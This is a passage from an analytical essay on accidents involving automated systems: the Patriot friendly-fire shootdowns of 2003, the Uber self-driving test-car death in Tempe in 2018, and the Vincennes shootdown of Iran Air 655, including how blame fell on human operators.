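The next incident took place on 24 March, about 30 miles south of Najaf, when a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The aircraft's instruments alerted the pilot, who assumed that the radar was Iraqi and fired an AGM-88 anti-radiation missile at it. The previous day, a Patriot crew had fired at an aircraft after mistaking it for an anti-radiation missile.

The F-16's missile hit the battery's radar. Nobody was hurt because the radar stood some distance from the main battery, according to an unnamed US official in Dawn's *F-16 attacks Patriot radar* (2003). Central Command, quoted in Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*, also said the missile had damaged the radar. Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of how software development contributes to military accidents, says the pilot destroyed the whole battery, but the reports from 2003 do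 not support this.

The F-16 pilot's mistake was different from the one that killed the Tornado's crew. In the Tornado case, Patriot's software had misidentified the type of object, and the Patriot crew had then fired on an ally. The F-16 pilot correctly recognised that an air-defence missile radar was tracking the aircraft and was mistaken only about which side it belonged to.

Patriot radars apparently often locked onto friendly aircraft. Ding quotes an F-16 pilot who said that the Patriots "were locking us up on a regular basis" and that pilots had no idea where the batteries were. According to Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile*, the Air Force insisted that the pilot who fired had not known the radar was a Patriot's. A pilot who knew how often these locks happened had good reason to suspect a friendly battery, but even a friendly lock was frightening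 after a Patriot had shot down the Tornado.

Central Command called the Tornado and F-16 incidents "separate and distinct", according to FlightGlobal's *Surface-to-air missile system investigated following 2 April loss of US Navy Hornet*. They did happen in different ways, but in both cases the people planning flights and the people placing batteries had not shared enough information. The Tornado's return procedures did not account for the batteries' positions, and at least some F-16 pilots did not know where the batteries were.

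### Missiles that were not there

The F/A-18 shootdown began with false ballistic missile tracks, which had been appearing on Patriot screens for weeks. This fault was unrelated to the first two incidents.

Riggs (2004), a Dallas television reporter, described the problem first-hand in *Blue On Blue*. He was with the Army's 5th Battalion, 52nd Air Defense Artillery, in Kuwait before the invasion. Once, when the symbol of an incoming missile was on the screens, an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, burst into the operations centre and shouted at the soldiers not to shoot. The soldiers told the reporters they had nearly shot down a Navy F-18. Commanders and soldiers said they had never seen such false tracks before they came to Kuwait. One officer reported them to higher command every day. Raytheon's trainer could not get the system to reproduce them, so crews could not practise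 telling a false missile from a real one.

Before the invasion, a Patriot battery in Jordan saw false missile tracks, but nobody told the Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait. According to an internal Army report, sharing this information could have reduced the problem. The report became public because someone mistakenly posted it on the website of Fort Bliss, an Army base in Texas.

Hawley attributes the false track of 2 April to electromagnetic interference between radars. Theodore Postol, a physicist and weapons analyst at MIT, suggested how this might work. A radar calculates an object's distance from the time its own signal takes to return. If several batteries are close together, one may pick up another's signal and calculate a position where there is nothing. The computer may then connect this false target with a real aircraft nearby. Pike added that the Army had never planned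 to operate so many batteries so close together.

Postol's explanation is a hypothesis, and he called an earlier version of it "an informed guess". Ding repeats the explanation as fact, citing that same paper. Hawley is a stronger source on the general cause because he had read the Army's classified findings, but he does not describe the mechanism in detail.

### From standby to launch

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted targets checked again before a battery fired. According to Hawley, they left the batteries in automatic mode but had them put their launchers on standby. The computer could still select a target, but it could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.

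This made the batteries safer only as long as the launchers stayed on standby. If a track already qualified as a target, the first launcher to become ready would automatically fire at it. The order to ready the launchers was therefore the last human decision before a launch, even though it sounded like a preparation, and the second look had to come before it.

Shortly after midnight on 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying one of two F/A-18s near Karbala, on the way back to the carrier USS *Kitty Hawk*. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) gives Central Command's version of what followed. One Patriot battery mistook White's aircraft for an Iraqi missile and notified the battalion's command centre, which also designated it as a missile. Seconds later, a second battery nearer the front detected the same supposed missile and concluded that it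 was aimed at the battery itself. Each report made the others more convincing, and the command centre then ordered the launch of two missiles.

The operators treated the second battery's report as independent confirmation of the first. It may not have been independent, because if the radars were interfering with one another, that interference could have produced the same false missile on both.

Hawley describes the end of the incident differently. In his account, the tactical director in the command centre gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare the batteries, not to launch. The director either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot it under pressure, and the first launcher to become ready fired.

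Riggs's sources in the Army support much of this. They said that an officer in the command centre told Echo Battery to bring its launchers "up to operate", which set off an automated launch of two missiles. Riggs published their account in February 2004, before Hawley started to investigate, so it cannot have come from Hawley's work. The sources were wrong, though, to say that the Tornado had appeared on the screen as a cruise missile. Both Hawley and the RAF board say it appeared as an anti-radiation missile.

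Hawley's earlier article *Not by widgets alone* (*Armed Forces Journal*, 2011) raises a doubt about the timing, because it says that some units began keeping their launchers on standby after the "fratricides", in the plural. If the practice began only after the second shootdown, it could not have contributed to it. Riggs's report makes such a late start unlikely, because nobody would have needed to bring up launchers that were already up.

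Central Command's version may be a shorter description of the same order, since bringing the launchers to ready did cause a launch. The evidence for the order is fairly good, but Hawley is the only source for the claim that the director did not mean to fire.

### The check that nobody had time to make

The crew had reasons to believe the track was a real missile. They had learned to distrust many of the false missiles, but according to Riggs's sources, this one did not look like any they had seen. The display showed a launch point in Iraq and an impact point at Echo Battery's position. Before the war, intelligence officers had told the battalion to expect heavy attacks with chemical warheads in that area.

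An operator could have called up more data on the track, including its speed, which should have distinguished an aircraft from a ballistic missile, but the interceptors launched before anyone had checked.

The Patriot screens also began showing the second F/A-18 as a ballistic missile, and Alpha Battery, about 100 miles to the south, received orders to launch. Its officers were farther back and had more time, so they examined the flight data and held their fire. The next day Echo Battery's screen showed 15 missiles at once. The battery had lost contact with the command centre and had authority to shoot, but its officers no longer trusted the system and did not fire. These reports come from the same unnamed sources, but if they are accurate, a crew could recognise a false missile when it had enough time or was suspicious enough of the system.

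Investigators found that the soldiers had violated standard launch procedures, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, though Central Command did not say which ones. Hawley reports that an Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director for failing to abort the interceptors in flight. Hawley thought the recommendation was unfair and relied on hindsight. A Central Command spokeswoman said in December 2004 that no disciplinary action was warranted. Both accounts can be true, since the board could only recommend a reprimand and the head of Central Command had asked for a review of the findings.

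### What the interceptors were aimed at

The battery fired two PAC-3s, a newer type of interceptor that destroys its target by colliding with it. Hawley argues that there was no missile near the predicted meeting point, so when the interceptors' seekers took over there, they found White's aircraft instead. He also thinks the launch crew never knew for certain that they had engaged an F/A-18. Their screens indicated that they had destroyed a ballistic missile, and according to Riggs's sources, the crew celebrated.

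Central Command described a different event, in which the operators saw White's aircraft and took it for a missile. In Hawley's account, the track did not represent the aircraft at all, and White was "in the wrong place at the wrong time". Hawley has not been entirely consistent, since his 2007 report says that Patriot misclassified the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile.

Postol's analysis partly supports the later account. According to MIT Technology Review, he found that two of the interceptors had made large course corrections to hit aircraft whose paths were very different from those of the supposed targets. An interceptor aimed at the aircraft's true position would not have needed to turn so far. Postol considered these corrections a fault in themselves, because a seeker should search only a limited area around the predicted point.

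But White's presence was probably not pure chance. The other F/A-18 also turned into a missile on the screens, and two such coincidences in one night would be remarkable. The false tracks seem to have been connected to real aircraft, as Postol's hypothesis would predict. In his hypothesis, interference created a false missile track and the computer linked it to a real aircraft. Both versions would then be partly right.

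Patriot batteries carry data recorders, but none of the battalion's was working on the night of the shootdown, so there are no recordings that might have settled the matter. Soldiers had often complained to Riggs that the recorders broke down and that spares were scarce.

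## The Uber test car death in Tempe, March 2018

The Tempe crash left much better records than the Patriot shootdowns. The car's software stored each sensor's detections, along with the classification and predicted path of each object. Cameras filmed the road and the person in the driver's seat. Uber gave these data to the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents. Investigators found that the speeds matched those on separate recorders that Volvo had built into the car. They depended on Uber's own logs, and on a playback that Uber prepared, for the classifications and predicted paths.

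On Sunday 18 March 2018, Rafaela Vasquez, who worked for Uber's Advanced Technologies Group, left the company's garage at 9:14 p.m. in a Volvo XC90. The car was to drive an 11.2-mile test loop through Tempe. At 9:58 p.m. it was on its second lap and had been driving itself for 19 minutes. It was heading north on Mill Avenue in the right-hand through lane at about 45 miles per hour, the speed limit. Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, was pushing a bicycle across the road from the central median on the car's left towards its right. The car hit her at 39 miles per hour, and she died at the scene.

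Herzberg was 380 feet south of the nearest crosswalk, and signs on the median told pedestrians to use it. But the median also had decorative brickwork that looked like a footpath. The city replaced the bricks with rocks after the crash.

### The last 5.6 seconds

The table follows the timeline in the NTSB's final report. "Static" means the software expected the object to stay where it was. The left lane is the through lane next to the car's own.

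| Time to impact (s) | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path | System action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (radar) | None; not on the car's path | Radar detects Herzberg and estimates her speed |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (lidar) | Static; not on the car's path | Treats her as a new object, with no history or speed |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle (lidar) | Static; not on the car's path | Starts again without a history |
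| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the left lane | Uses the new history and the goal for a vehicle |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between static and along the left lane | Discards the history at each change |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle (lidar) | Static; not on the car's path | Starts again without a history |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | Uses the new history and the goal for a bicycle |
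| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other (lidar) | Static; partly on the car's path | Plans to steer around her to the right |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle (lidar) | In the car's lane; fully on its path | Finds that the steering plan no longer works; begins action suppression |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; fully on its path | Ends action suppression, sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | | | Disengages as Vasquez takes the steering wheel |

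The car slowed by almost six miles per hour over these seconds for a right turn at the next intersection, not for Herzberg. The software had planned this slowdown 3.6 seconds before impact.

Some early accounts of the crash give slightly different times, taken from the NTSB's *Preliminary Report* of May 2018, which put the first detection at about 6 seconds before impact and the need for emergency braking at 1.3 seconds.

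### How the software lost track of her

Herzberg crossed at a fairly steady pace. She was about 10 feet from the median when the radar first detected her. At 3.9 seconds before impact she had just entered the left lane, which began about 20 feet from the median, judging by the lane widths, so she was walking at roughly six feet per second. At that speed she would have reached the car's lane about 1.6 seconds before impact, and the lidar detected her partly in it at 1.5 seconds. A straight line through the first two positions would have shown that she was about to walk into the car's lane.

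The software could not project Herzberg's path from her earlier positions because it discarded them whenever it changed her classification. It first lost information about her 0.4 seconds after detecting her. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the radar had estimated her speed, but the lidar then registered her as an unknown object with no history.

Between 3.8 and 2.7 seconds before impact, the software switched its classification of her several times between "vehicle" and "other". Each time it classified her as "other", it predicted that she would stay where she was. When it classified her as a "vehicle" for more than one reading in a row, it predicted that she would travel up the left lane like a car. Neither prediction put her in the test car's path.

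The lost history does not explain everything, however. From 2.6 to 1.5 seconds before impact, the software continuously classed her as a bicycle, so it could collect a new history, in which she walked about six feet sideways. Yet it kept predicting that she would travel along the left lane, as a cyclist normally would. The goal assigned to bicycles seems to have outweighed her actual movement, but this is uncertain because the NTSB notes that path prediction depended on many factors that its timeline leaves out. Still, it suggests that keeping the history might not have been enough while the class was wrong.

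At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software changed Herzberg's classification back to "other" and again treated her as stationary, so it planned to pass her on the right. She was walking to the right, and this plan would have steered the car into her path.

The software detected the emergency 0.3 seconds later, when it classed her as a bicycle again. By then she was in the car's lane, and the software usually predicted that a bicycle would travel along its lane. It had therefore probably still not predicted that she would cross the road, but a cyclist riding ahead of the car would also have been in its way.

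### Why she was never a "pedestrian"

It is unclear why the software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. The NTSB attributes this to the lack of a crosswalk, because Uber had not designed the system to account for jaywalkers. This explains the failure to predict her path better than it explains the failure to classify her. The software assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, but it could still predict that they would cross if it kept classifying them as pedestrians. It must therefore have been able to classify people as pedestrians away from a crosswalk.

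Darkness may partly explain why the system misidentified Herzberg. In the recording from its forward camera, she becomes visible only about two seconds before impact, and the timeline attributes the classifications to radar and lidar. The bicycle she was pushing may also have contributed, because the sensors were detecting two classes of object close together. Both explanations are guesses. The NTSB did not settle the question, and remarked that identifying objects is hard for any automated driving system.

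The software's lack of a goal for jaywalkers is harder to excuse than its misclassification, because Uber had prepared its operators for this common hazard. Uber's test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and operators told the NTSB that they routinely encountered jaywalkers. Their training also covered jaywalkers, using motorised dummies as pedestrians on a closed course.

### The suppressed second

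At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was travelling at 43 miles per hour, and preventing the collision would have required braking beyond Uber's limits. Uber limited how quickly braking could build up, so the car would have needed 1.4 seconds just to reach the maximum permitted braking. The software therefore treated the situation as an emergency and began action suppression.

The software still predicted a collision when the one-second suppression period ended. Vasquez had not taken control, and the system had not alerted her to the emergency.

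Braking within the limits could no longer prevent the collision, so the software sounded an alert and planned to slow the car gradually instead of braking hard. The car was about 12 feet from Herzberg by this time. The NTSB could not tell whether the car had begun to slow under this plan before Vasquez took the wheel.

The preliminary report, citing Uber, stated that emergency braking was not enabled at all while the computer was driving and that the system was not designed to alert the operator. The final report corrects both points, though in Tempe the car did not brake hard and alerted the operator only 0.2 seconds before impact.

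In its preliminary report, the NTSB also said that all aspects of the self-driving system were "operating normally", with no fault messages. This supports the common summary that the machine worked as designed, but only in a limited sense. The system could warn the operator about a failed sensor, a data recording problem or the car being about to leave the mapped area, but the NTSB describes no warning for an object whose classification kept changing. The software could therefore go more than four seconds without correctly identifying a person in the road and still report no fault.

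### Where the operator was looking

A camera facing the driver's seat recorded where Vasquez looked. The car was moving on public roads for 31.5 minutes before the crash, and she spent 34 per cent of that time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. Her longest glance lasted 26.5 seconds and happened on the first lap, on the same section of Mill Avenue where the car later hit Herzberg.

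In the nearly three minutes before the crash, Vasquez looked down 23 times, seven of them for at least three seconds. The last glance began about 6 seconds before impact, shortly before the radar detected Herzberg. Vasquez looked up again about 1 second before impact, began to steer left 0.02 seconds before it, and braked 0.7 seconds after it. She looked up before the alert sounded, so the alert cannot have prompted her to do so.

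The Tempe police counted more than 200 downward glances in 22 minutes, or about nine a minute, according to KJZZ's *Police Report Faults Back-Up Driver In Deadly Autonomous Uber Crash* (2018). The NTSB's count for the last three minutes is similar, at almost eight a minute. Sperling's *Arizona Uber Driver Was Streaming ‘The Voice’ on Hulu* (2018) reports that the police estimated she looked up 0.5 seconds before impact, later than the NTSB's estimate. On both accounts, she looked up too late to avoid the collision.

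It is less certain what she was looking at. Before the trip, the camera filmed her taking a phone from a backpack and placing it at the bottom of the console, out of view. The streaming company's records show that her account was playing a television programme from 9:16 to 9:59 p.m., throughout the drive on public roads. KJZZ identifies the programme as *The Voice*, on Hulu.

Vasquez told the NTSB that she had put her personal phone in her purse and was attending to the tablet that operators used to communicate with the driving system. The tablet recorded no touches during the last 19 minutes. She could have looked at it without touching it, but it was mounted above where she was looking. Green, in *Death By Uber 4*, a critique of the police and NTSB investigations, reports another explanation from Vasquez, that she was using the messaging app Slack for work. The camera showed her looking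 down but did not show the phone's screen, so the conclusion that she was watching television is a strong inference from the phone's position and the streaming records.

According to the preliminary report, the street lights did not directly illuminate the place where Herzberg crossed. But investigators who later visited at the same time of night found that visibility was considerably better than in the crash video. They also established that nothing blocked the view of Herzberg from the driver's seat during the last 5.6 seconds before the crash. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

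### From two operators to one

When Vasquez joined Uber in June 2017, its test cars carried two people. According to the NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman’s Factual Report*, the "pilot" in the driver's seat watched how the car drove and stood ready to take over. The "co-pilot" noted abnormal driving, called out road signs, helped navigate and kept in contact with the base.

In the autumn of 2017 Uber phased out the co-pilot. Operators could now record an event with one or two taps on the new tablet, so the company decided that one person could do both jobs. The change also let Uber increase the number of test cars. Vasquez began training to operate a car alone on 25 October 2017, less than five months before the crash.

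The tablet made recording easier, but the remaining operator now had to look away from the road to use it. Uber had also removed a second person who might have noticed a hazard and who, the NTSB suggested, would have reminded the operator to pay attention.

Uber had strict rules for operators working alone. They had to keep their hands hovering over the steering wheel and a foot over the brake pedal. The company banned hand-held phones while driving and put up posters about the ban near the drivers' lounge. Under its disciplinary policy, using a phone in a test car would lead to dismissal.

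But Uber did little to enforce these rules. Cameras inside the cars would have shown whether operators followed them, yet supervisors seldom watched the recordings, and usually only after someone reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking the phone rules. It dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. With so few checks, nobody could know how many other operators were breaking the phone rules.

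The NTSB found no evidence that anyone at Uber had reviewed recordings of Vasquez before the crash. She had no disciplinary record and had received a performance bonus for the last quarter of 2017. She had completed the test loop 73 times in autonomous mode. The NTSB linked her distraction to automation complacency, the tendency to monitor a system less closely when it rarely fails.

### The disabled Volvo brakes

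The Volvo came with its own collision-avoidance system, City Safety, which could warn the driver and brake automatically for vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists. It could prevent or soften a collision with a pedestrian at up to 43 miles per hour, slightly below the test car's speed for most of its approach to Herzberg. City Safety was active when a person drove the car but switched off automatically when Uber's system took control.

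According to the preliminary report, Uber said it had not enabled emergency braking manoeuvres under computer control because it wanted to make erratic behaviour less likely. The report defined those manoeuvres in terms of Uber's own system, but Fortune (2018) wrote that Uber had disabled Volvo's emergency braking to "reduce the potential for erratic behavior". The final report gives two other reasons for switching off Volvo's system, City Safety. Uber's radars used the same frequencies as Volvo's, so each system was likely to misinterpret the other's signals. Volvo had also not designed the brake module to prioritise one system's commands if both signalled it to brake.

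These engineering problems were real, but Uber had solved them by the time it resumed testing in December 2018, nine months after the crash. It had changed the frequency of its radars and worked out with Volvo which system should have priority. Until then, it had tested with Volvo's City Safety system switched off, without fully replacing what that system could do. Volvo's later simulations suggest that City Safety would have prevented the crash or greatly reduced the impact speed.

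### The probable cause

The NTSB adopted its final report on 19 November 2019. It named one probable cause and five contributing factors.

| Status | Responsible party | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Probable cause | The vehicle operator | Failure to monitor the driving environment and the automated driving system, because her personal cell phone visually distracted her throughout the trip |
| Contributing | Uber Advanced Technologies Group | Inadequate safety risk assessment procedures |
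| Contributing | Uber Advanced Technologies Group | Ineffective oversight of vehicle operators |
| Contributing | Uber Advanced Technologies Group | Lack of adequate mechanisms for addressing operators' automation complacency |
| Further contributing | The pedestrian | Crossing Mill Avenue outside a crosswalk while impaired |
| Further contributing | Arizona Department of Transportation | Insufficient oversight of automated vehicle testing |

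The NTSB described all three of Uber's failings as "a consequence of its inadequate safety culture". The group had a technical team for system safety, but no operational safety division, no dedicated safety manager and no formal safety plan. Its head of operations also acted as safety manager but had no experience in safety management.

The finding about Herzberg is less firm than it appears in the table. A blood test showed a high level of methamphetamine, which can affect perception and judgement, but the NTSB said only that her decision to cross was "possibly" due to drug use.

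Arizona had required little of companies that tested automated cars. On 1 March 2018, 17 days before the crash, the governor issued an order that required companies testing cars with nobody inside to submit a written statement. Companies testing cars with an operator only had to follow existing laws and regulations. Uber's car had an operator, so the company did not have to submit a safety plan for the state to review.

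The list of causes omits the driving software, and Green objects to this. He points out that the software failed to identify Herzberg, did not ask the operator to take over in time, and waited a second after recognising the emergency. He mistakenly writes that it finally identified her as a pedestrian 1.2 seconds before impact, when it had classed her as a bicycle.

The NTSB found that Uber had not adequately managed the risk that the software would misclassify a person crossing the road and fail to predict her path. It also found that withholding emergency braking when a crash was unavoidable had made testing more dangerous. It listed these faults in its findings but left them out of the probable cause, because it expected a system under development to make mistakes and held that the danger depended on the safeguards around it. The main safeguard in Tempe was a single operator, whom Uber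 rarely checked.

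## The view that the operators failed and the machines worked

This explanation had strong official support in 1988. Aegis had recorded the airliner correctly, and the false reports of an F-14, a military code and a descent all came from people. Fogarty thought Rogers "might not have engaged" if he had relied only on the information in the ship's computer.

In his endorsement of the inquiry, Crowe wrote that Aegis "performed as designed" and that its sensor data were accurate. He noted that its radar's long range normally gives a crew more time to judge an aircraft. *Vincennes* was too close to the airfield to get that extra time, and Crowe blamed this on geography rather than the machine.

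The Navy had an interest in protecting Aegis, but that is not a good reason to doubt the data, because *Sides* tracked the same climb on its own radar. The defence of 14 carrier groups depended on Aegis, and specialists from its programme helped to analyse the tapes. In August 1988 *Time* reported speculation in Washington that officials had leaked the finding of human error to head off criticism of the system.

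Tempe's police chief took a similar view of the Uber crash, telling a reporter soon afterwards that Uber "would likely not be at fault" and that charges against the operator were possible. The NTSB was much more critical of Uber, but it calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start braking. The car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before impact, just after she entered the left lane, and a driver watching the road should have been able to see her from then on.

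This estimate is probably cautious. Police tests showed that the car could stop from 44 miles per hour in 2.1 seconds, and the NTSB seems to have subtracted that from the time left before impact. But a car braking to a stop covers only about half the distance it would cover in the same time at full speed, so the driver could have started braking about a second later and still stopped in time.

The Patriot shootdowns are much harder to explain as operator failure, because the crews' screens were wrong. Anyone who blames the crews has to argue that they should have realized this. The Army board made roughly that argument about the tactical director, because it thought there was enough evidence after the launch to abort the interceptors. Hawley replied that both crews "did what they had been trained to do", and that their commanders had encouraged them to trust the system.

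### "Performed as designed"

A machine can perform as designed even if the design is unsuitable for the job. Fogarty and Crowe both praised Aegis and then recommended changes to it. Fogarty wanted the Navy to consider showing altitude on the large screens and making the IFF range gate follow the selected aircraft. Crowe suggested marking each aircraft on the large screens as ascending or descending. After watching a partial reconstruction of the shootdown on a mock-up of the system, he thought a captain needed a way to separate crucial information from the rest.

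Fogarty also wrote that the Navy's tools for telling friendly aircraft from hostile ones were designed mainly for the open ocean, and that its weapons could often react faster than its sensors could evaluate a target. Each admiral's views were consistent, because Aegis could meet its specification and still leave its operators prone to certain mistakes.

The reuse of the airliner's first track number is another example. *The Vicennes incident*, a study from the Naval Postgraduate School, also examines whether this reuse confused the crew about the airliner's altitude. If it did, the crew made a mistake that a different numbering scheme would have prevented.

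The phrase also applies to the Tornado, whose flight profile met criteria that programmers had written in advance, and to the one-second delay in Uber's braking. It does not apply to the F/A-18, because nobody designed Patriot to turn radar interference into missile tracks.

### Scenario fulfilment

If the displays on *Vincennes* were right, the inquiry had to explain why experienced sailors reported a descent. The two Navy medical specialists who advised Fogarty arrived after the formal hearing had closed. They described "scenario fulfilment", in which a person convinced of what is happening may unconsciously misread or reject information that conflicts with that belief.

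The crew already had good reason to expect an attack, and the single Mode II reply seemed to confirm that an F-14 was coming. According to Fogarty, the tactical information coordinator then unconsciously distorted the data he passed on so that it matched the attack he expected.

The coordinator's testimony gives this some support. He said he used every gap on the voice circuit to remind the senior officers of the aircraft, because he feared the gun battle would distract them. By the end he was reportedly yelling, although the console in front of him showed the altitude rising. He also thought the officer in charge of the ship's air-defence team was weak and inexperienced. Fogarty concluded that the coordinator had taken over as leader and that everyone had accepted his reports. General George Crist, the head of Central Command, found the specialists' explanation the most reasonable one in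 the inquiry.

Three other crew members also believed that the aircraft was descending, but Crowe noted that they may have heard this from the coordinator rather than concluding it independently.

Expectation explains fairly well why the crew accepted the Mode II reply and treated the pilot's silence as hostile, but it explains the reported descent less well. The crew had believed for about three minutes that the aircraft was an F-14 before Rogers began to receive wrong altitudes. If the belief alone distorted the coordinator's reading, it should have done so earlier. Growing stress could account for the delay, but the inquiry had no independent measure of the coordinator's stress. It inferred the distortion largely from the mismatch between his reports and the tapes, which the distortion was supposed to explain. Fogarty also thought it "entirely possible" that the coordinator had confused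 range with altitude.

The evidence for why nobody corrected him is firmer. The captain's air-warfare adviser told the inquiry that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people". He had worked with these operators before and considered them reliable. Crist pointed out that a quick look at the display in front of the adviser would have shown the aircraft climbing. The adviser trusted his colleagues without checking, a mistake that can be explained without distorted perception.

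### Error and blame

Crowe accepted that the crew had made mistakes but denied that they were culpable. Fogarty judged Rogers by whether he had behaved reasonably given the information and time he had, even if he was wrong about the facts. He found that Rogers had acted prudently and that no one in the Navy had been negligent. Crowe added that a captain in battle has to rely on subordinates and cannot check every report. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reports that Carlucci said at the press conference on the findings that the question was whether the mistakes had been critical and had resulted from negligence.

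Crowe also argued that the mistakes had made little difference, because the crew would have treated the aircraft as a possible enemy even without the Mode II report. He thought the report of a descent was unlikely to have been decisive either. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* quotes him as saying that even together the mistakes did not change the picture "in a decisive way".

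This defence of the crew weakens the argument that operator error caused the shootdown. If Rogers would have fired even with correct reports, the cause must lie in his orders and his situation. Crist disagreed with Crowe and thought the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Crist's view seems somewhat more plausible, because Rogers had already held his fire once when a single piece of evidence did not fit an attack. A correct report that the aircraft was climbing might have made him hesitate again, though by then he had very little time left.

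### Criticism of Captain Rogers

Fogarty praised Rogers for waiting until the aircraft was well within 15 miles. Some other naval officers were more concerned with how Rogers had got into the gun battle. David Carlson, who commanded *Sides*, was the sharpest public critic. In a 1989 article, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Vincennes Too Aggressive in Downing Jet, Officer Writes*, he described the cruiser's actions as "consistently aggressive" and said it had been nicknamed "Robo Cruiser". He suspected that its crew wanted to show what Aegis could do.

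In a later case study published by the U.S. Naval Institute, Carlson traced these concerns to 2 June, the second day of the ship's first Gulf patrol. An Iranian frigate had stopped a merchant ship to search it, as international law allowed. Rogers ordered *Sides* to take a position about 1,500 yards behind the frigate. Robert Hattan, then captain of *Sides*, protested that this would inflame the situation. Headquarters agreed, removed *Sides* from Rogers's control and told *Vincennes* to back off. In his book, Rogers described himself as cautious during the incident and dated it to 14 June. He later accepted that the date was wrong.

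The Naval History and Heritage Command also describes Rogers as particularly aggressive and says he repeatedly lobbied the task force commander for a more active role. On the morning of 3 July he moved *Vincennes* 50 miles from its assigned station, and a superior countermanded the move. He turned back towards the strait at full speed after the Iranian boats fired near his helicopter.

The helicopter's pilot admitted to investigators that he had flown within two to three miles of the boats, although his orders were to stay at least four miles away. Rogers gave different reasons for going north. He told the case study's author that he wanted to bring the helicopter under the protection of his air defences, but he told another reporter that the ship lost contact with it beyond 15 miles. The case study disputes the first reason because the ship's missiles already covered the helicopter, which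 could also fly away at three times the ship's speed.

The case study also disputes Fogarty's finding that two boats turned towards the US ships before Rogers asked for permission to fire. According to the case study, Rogers asked at 0639Z, entered Iranian waters at about 0640Z and received permission at 0641Z. The boats turned only at 0642Z, a time Crowe gave to a congressional committee in 1992. If this timeline is correct, the turn cannot have prompted the request, and Rogers seems to have decided to fight the boats before they turned towards him. They could still have been dangerous, since one had already fired near the helicopter.

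Carlson was not a neutral witness, because he did not question the identification when he heard that *Vincennes* planned to fire. He later accepted some responsibility for this and said he had assumed that the crew of an Aegis cruiser knew something he did not. His criticism helps explain why the crew were in a gun battle when the airliner took off, but not why they mistook it for an F-14. Without that battle, Rogers would have had more attention for the aircraft and less reason to connect it with an attack.

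If Captain Rogers's critics are right, the most serious human failure was his decision to seek a fight. The official account attributed the mistakes to his subordinates and cleared him.

### Legal and disciplinary outcomes

| Event | Person or organisation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655 | Captain Rogers | No disciplinary action; later received the Legion of Merit, a military decoration |
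| Iran Air 655 | The captain's air-warfare adviser | Carlucci withdrew a letter of censure |
| Iran Air 655 | US government | Agreed in 1996 to pay $61.8 million to the families of Iranian victims |
| Tornado | Patriot crew | Central Command found no negligence and disciplined nobody |
| F/A-18 | Tactical director | An Army board recommended a reprimand; Central Command later said that no disciplinary action was warranted |
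| Tempe | Rafaela Vasquez | Pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023; received three years of supervised probation |
| Tempe | Uber | Prosecutors brought no criminal charges |

The letter of censure was the closest the Navy came to punishing anyone on *Vincennes*, though it was officially non-punitive and Carlucci withdrew it. It faulted Lieutenant Commander Lustig for not adequately verifying the information he gave the captain, the same failure Crist had criticised.

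The United States offered compensation soon after the shootdown but maintained that it had acted in self-defence. Iran sued at the International Court of Justice in 1989. The two governments settled in February 1996, and the United States expressed deep regret without admitting legal liability. The settlement provided $61.8 million for the families of the 248 Iranians who died.

In the Tempe case, prosecutors considered Uber and its operator separately. The case went first to Yavapai County because prosecutors in Maricopa County, which includes Tempe, had a possible conflict of interest after working with Uber on a safety campaign. In March 2019 the Yavapai county attorney, Sheila Polk, concluded that there was no basis for holding Uber criminally liable as a corporation. Her decision came eight months before the NTSB published its findings on Uber's safety culture. The case then returned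 to Maricopa County, where a grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. She eventually pleaded guilty to a less serious charge.

The NTSB investigates to prevent further accidents and does not assign fault or blame, so its probable cause is not a verdict on Vasquez's guilt. US law bars the use of its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages.

### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argues that after an accident, people tend to blame the human operator nearest to an automated system, even if that person had little control over the system. Elish compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

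She considers this more than ordinary scapegoating because the way people design and regulate such systems encourages it. In aviation, an autopilot may do most of the flying, but US rules make the pilot responsible throughout. The certification standards treat the autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over, so if the handover then goes wrong, only the pilot is left to blame.

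Elish's examples include Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked its speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled the aircraft. News reports focused on the pilots' confusion. One report mentioned only in its second half that Airbus had already begun replacing the sensors on that model.

Elish expects operators to attract more blame when an accident is immediately public and the machine has "performed as designed". Neither was true of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, and the press blamed the computer. The technicians could tell that it had malfunctioned only when patients felt pain, and investigators had months to examine the fault before the public heard about it.

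The Tempe crash fits this description well. It made the news immediately, and television stations soon showed video of Vasquez looking down. Elish wrote before prosecutors charged Vasquez but noted that charges were possible. Vasquez became the only criminal defendant, although she had not chosen to remove the second operator, switch off Volvo's automatic brakes or delay the car's response to an emergency.

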